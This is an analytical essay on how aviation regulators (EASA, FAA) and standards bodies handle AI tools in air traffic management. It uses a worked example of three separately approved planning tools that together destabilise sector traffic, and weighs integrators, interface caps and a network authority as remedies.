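System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control actions instead of failures. For each action, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, not take it, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long. For example, an instruction to move eight flights south is dangerous if another tool has just moved them. Analysts can use STPA to find this hazard before any software exists, but they still need a simulation or a stability calculation to determine how many tools can safely act on the same traffic.

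Fault trees remain useful for power supplies, radios and other equipment that breaks. SESAR's safety guidance for European air traffic management goes beyond them by including a "success approach", in which assessors ask whether a design is safe when everything works as intended. Assessors would find the triple correction this way, provided that they included the other organisations' tools in "everything".

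### The case for small steps

EASA has good reasons to deal with single systems first. A loop calculation requires a figure for how strongly each tool responds, and nobody can supply one for a model whose behaviour its own maker doesn't understand. Most AI in air traffic management is still advisory, so EASA can learn from modest uses before it approves software that acts alone. The agency expects these near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Rules written now for dozens of interacting AI systems would rest mostly on simulations, and detailed rules that proved wrong could be hard to remove.

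The weakness of EASA's levels is that they rise as the human role shrinks, regardless of how many systems act on the same traffic. Three Level 1 tools can cause an oscillation if busy planners accept their advice. A regulator could therefore spend years at Level 1, see each tool perform well, and learn little about how the tools interact unless somebody deliberately looked.

EASA's approach to proportionality has a similar gap. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An airline dispatcher can verify that a new route is legal, avoids storms and leaves the flight with enough fuel, but that check doesn't show that two other tools are moving flights into the same sector.

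The FAA has chosen a similarly gradual approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan, not a set of requirements. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards.

In the United States, the FAA runs all 22 en route centres, so many combinations of systems that would cross organisational borders in Europe stay within a single operator. This makes them easier to test, because the FAA needs to ask only its suppliers for copies of the software. However, the FAA also regulates the service it provides, and it does not operate the airlines' planning tools.

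Both regulators are waiting for the same standard. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, have worked together on AI since 2019. Their standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, sets out how to develop and check aviation systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

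A companion report on reinforcement learning, planned for June 2027, will identify gaps in the standard. Developers of learned separation policies will therefore wait longest for agreed methods. The standard covers the development of systems and equipment. It could make the evidence for different products easier to compare, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for the airspace where those products interact.

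### Three approved tools and one oscillation

Suppose three tools try to keep a sector at 34 flights an hour, with a safe limit of 40. An air traffic provider runs one, a flow manager runs another, and a large airline runs the third. Each tool comes from a different supplier and, at every update, moves 80% of the flights needed to correct the deviation. A quieter neighbouring sector takes or supplies the difference. If n tools act at the same moment on the same data, the deviation x changes by

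x(t+1) = (1 − 0.8·n)·x(t)

With one tool, the multiplier is 0.2 and a deviation disappears quickly. With two tools, it is −0.6, so the traffic swings but settles. With three, it is −1.4, and each swing is larger than the last. If a sector with three tools starts at 39 flights, within its limit, the next four updates give 27, 44, 20 and 53. Human planners would soon step in, but the sector exceeds its limit at the second update.

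The order of installation determines who has to look for this problem. Suppose the provider installs its tool in January. It assesses the change, finds a multiplier of 0.2 and passes. The flow manager installs its tool in May and has to inform the provider. They test both tools together under an agreed assumption that no other tool corrects the same sector, find a multiplier of −0.6 and also pass. In September the airline installs its planner, which makes the assumption false. Regulation 2017/373 doesn't require the airline to notify anyone, because the airline is not a provider under that law.

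If the airline had installed its tool in January and the provider in September, the provider would have had to assess the interaction, at least if it knew about the airline's tool. The order of installation determines whether anyone has a clear duty to test the three products together, even though they are equally dangerous in either order.

After the swings begin, knowledge and power are divided as follows:

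| Organisation | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic provider | Swings in its own sectors | Its own tool, and how many flights it accepts |
| Flow manager | Planned demand across many sectors | Its own tool, and departure slots |
| Airline | Its own reroutes and delays | Its own tool |
| Suppliers | Logs that their customers share | Their own software, in a later version |
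| National authority | Reports from organisations it oversees | Orders to those organisations |

The provider has to act first because it is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. It can immediately cap the number of flights it accepts. Switching off any one of the three tools would also restore stability, but the provider controls only its own tool. It may therefore have to switch off a tool it tested properly while the airline keeps using the one that made the system unstable.

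Finding the cause takes longer. The flow manager probably has the best view, but a flight plan doesn't show whether an airline changed a route because of a storm, a fuel price or another tool's reroute. Investigators would need all three sets of logs, with synchronized timestamps, to reconstruct the loop. No AI-specific aviation rule yet requires the three operators to keep logs in a form that investigators could combine.

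Liability law may eventually give suppliers a reason to test their tools with competitors' tools. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. But the directive provides for compensation after harm has happened, and suppliers could still dispute whether a combination was foreseeable.

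### An integrator, a standard or a network authority

One answer is to appoint an integrator, an organisation that is responsible for the combined behaviour and can refuse a component. Aircraft manufacturers already act as integrators. Airbus buys engines and avionics from other companies but has to show that the whole aircraft is safe. An integrator for the sector would run all three tools in a simulator, find the multiplier of −1.4 and either reject the last installation or require a weaker response.

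Joint testing works well within one control centre, where the provider buys the equipment and can make such testing a condition of the contract. It is much harder across a continent. Nobody holds the equivalent of an aircraft's certificate for a whole airspace, and a provider can't make the hundreds of airlines that may fly through a sector submit their planning software for testing.

A common interface standard avoids central testing by limiting what each tool may do. In the example, the traffic settles as long as the tools' combined correction stays below 200% of the deviation. If the standard caps each tool at 50%, three tools have a multiplier of −0.5 and are stable. A fourth brings it to −1, so the swings continue at the same size, and a fifth makes them grow. A cap of 30% would allow six tools, but a tool working alone would need six updates to reduce a deviation of ten flights to about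 one, compared with two updates at 80%.

The standard also has to limit the age of the data. If every tool works from figures that are one update old, the combined correction must stay below 100% instead of 200%, and even the two-tool arrangement that passed in May would be unstable. Specifying the message format without the response and the timing would not prevent this instability.

Tools could also share their intended changes before making them, so that other tools could allow for them. European rule-makers are already working on better data exchange, including a November 2025 EASA proposal on sharing flight and flow information. Sharing plans would help, but it would not show how strongly another company's software will react to the next change.

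A network-wide authority could keep a register of the tools in use and assign each one a share of the correction. With current data, three tools that each corrected a third of the deviation would remove it in one update. If two unregistered tools with the same settings were also running, the multiplier would be −0.67, which is still stable. If the data were one update old, shares of a third would keep the traffic swinging indefinitely, so the authority would have to assign smaller ones.

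EUROCONTROL would be the obvious candidate in Europe, since it already manages flows across national borders. It would need new powers over airlines' software, or at least the power to make airlines declare it. Judging its own planning tool against others would be a conflict of interest, so a separate body should approve the shares. If every tool depended on the authority's instructions, an outage or a faulty instruction would affect them all at once. Each tool would need a cautious default for when the connection fails.

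For planning hours ahead, the best arrangement is probably a network authority that keeps a register of tools, supported by a standard that sets safe defaults. Any airline or air traffic provider that adds or updates a tool should have to test it with the registered ones. This would close the gap in the September case without requiring every company to retest whenever one of them makes a small change.

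Drones that meet at a crossing have only seconds to react, too little time for a central authority to resolve each encounter. They need a common standard for who gives way, as TCAS II has for vertical manoeuvres. The authority would decide before takeoff which products and versions may fly together.
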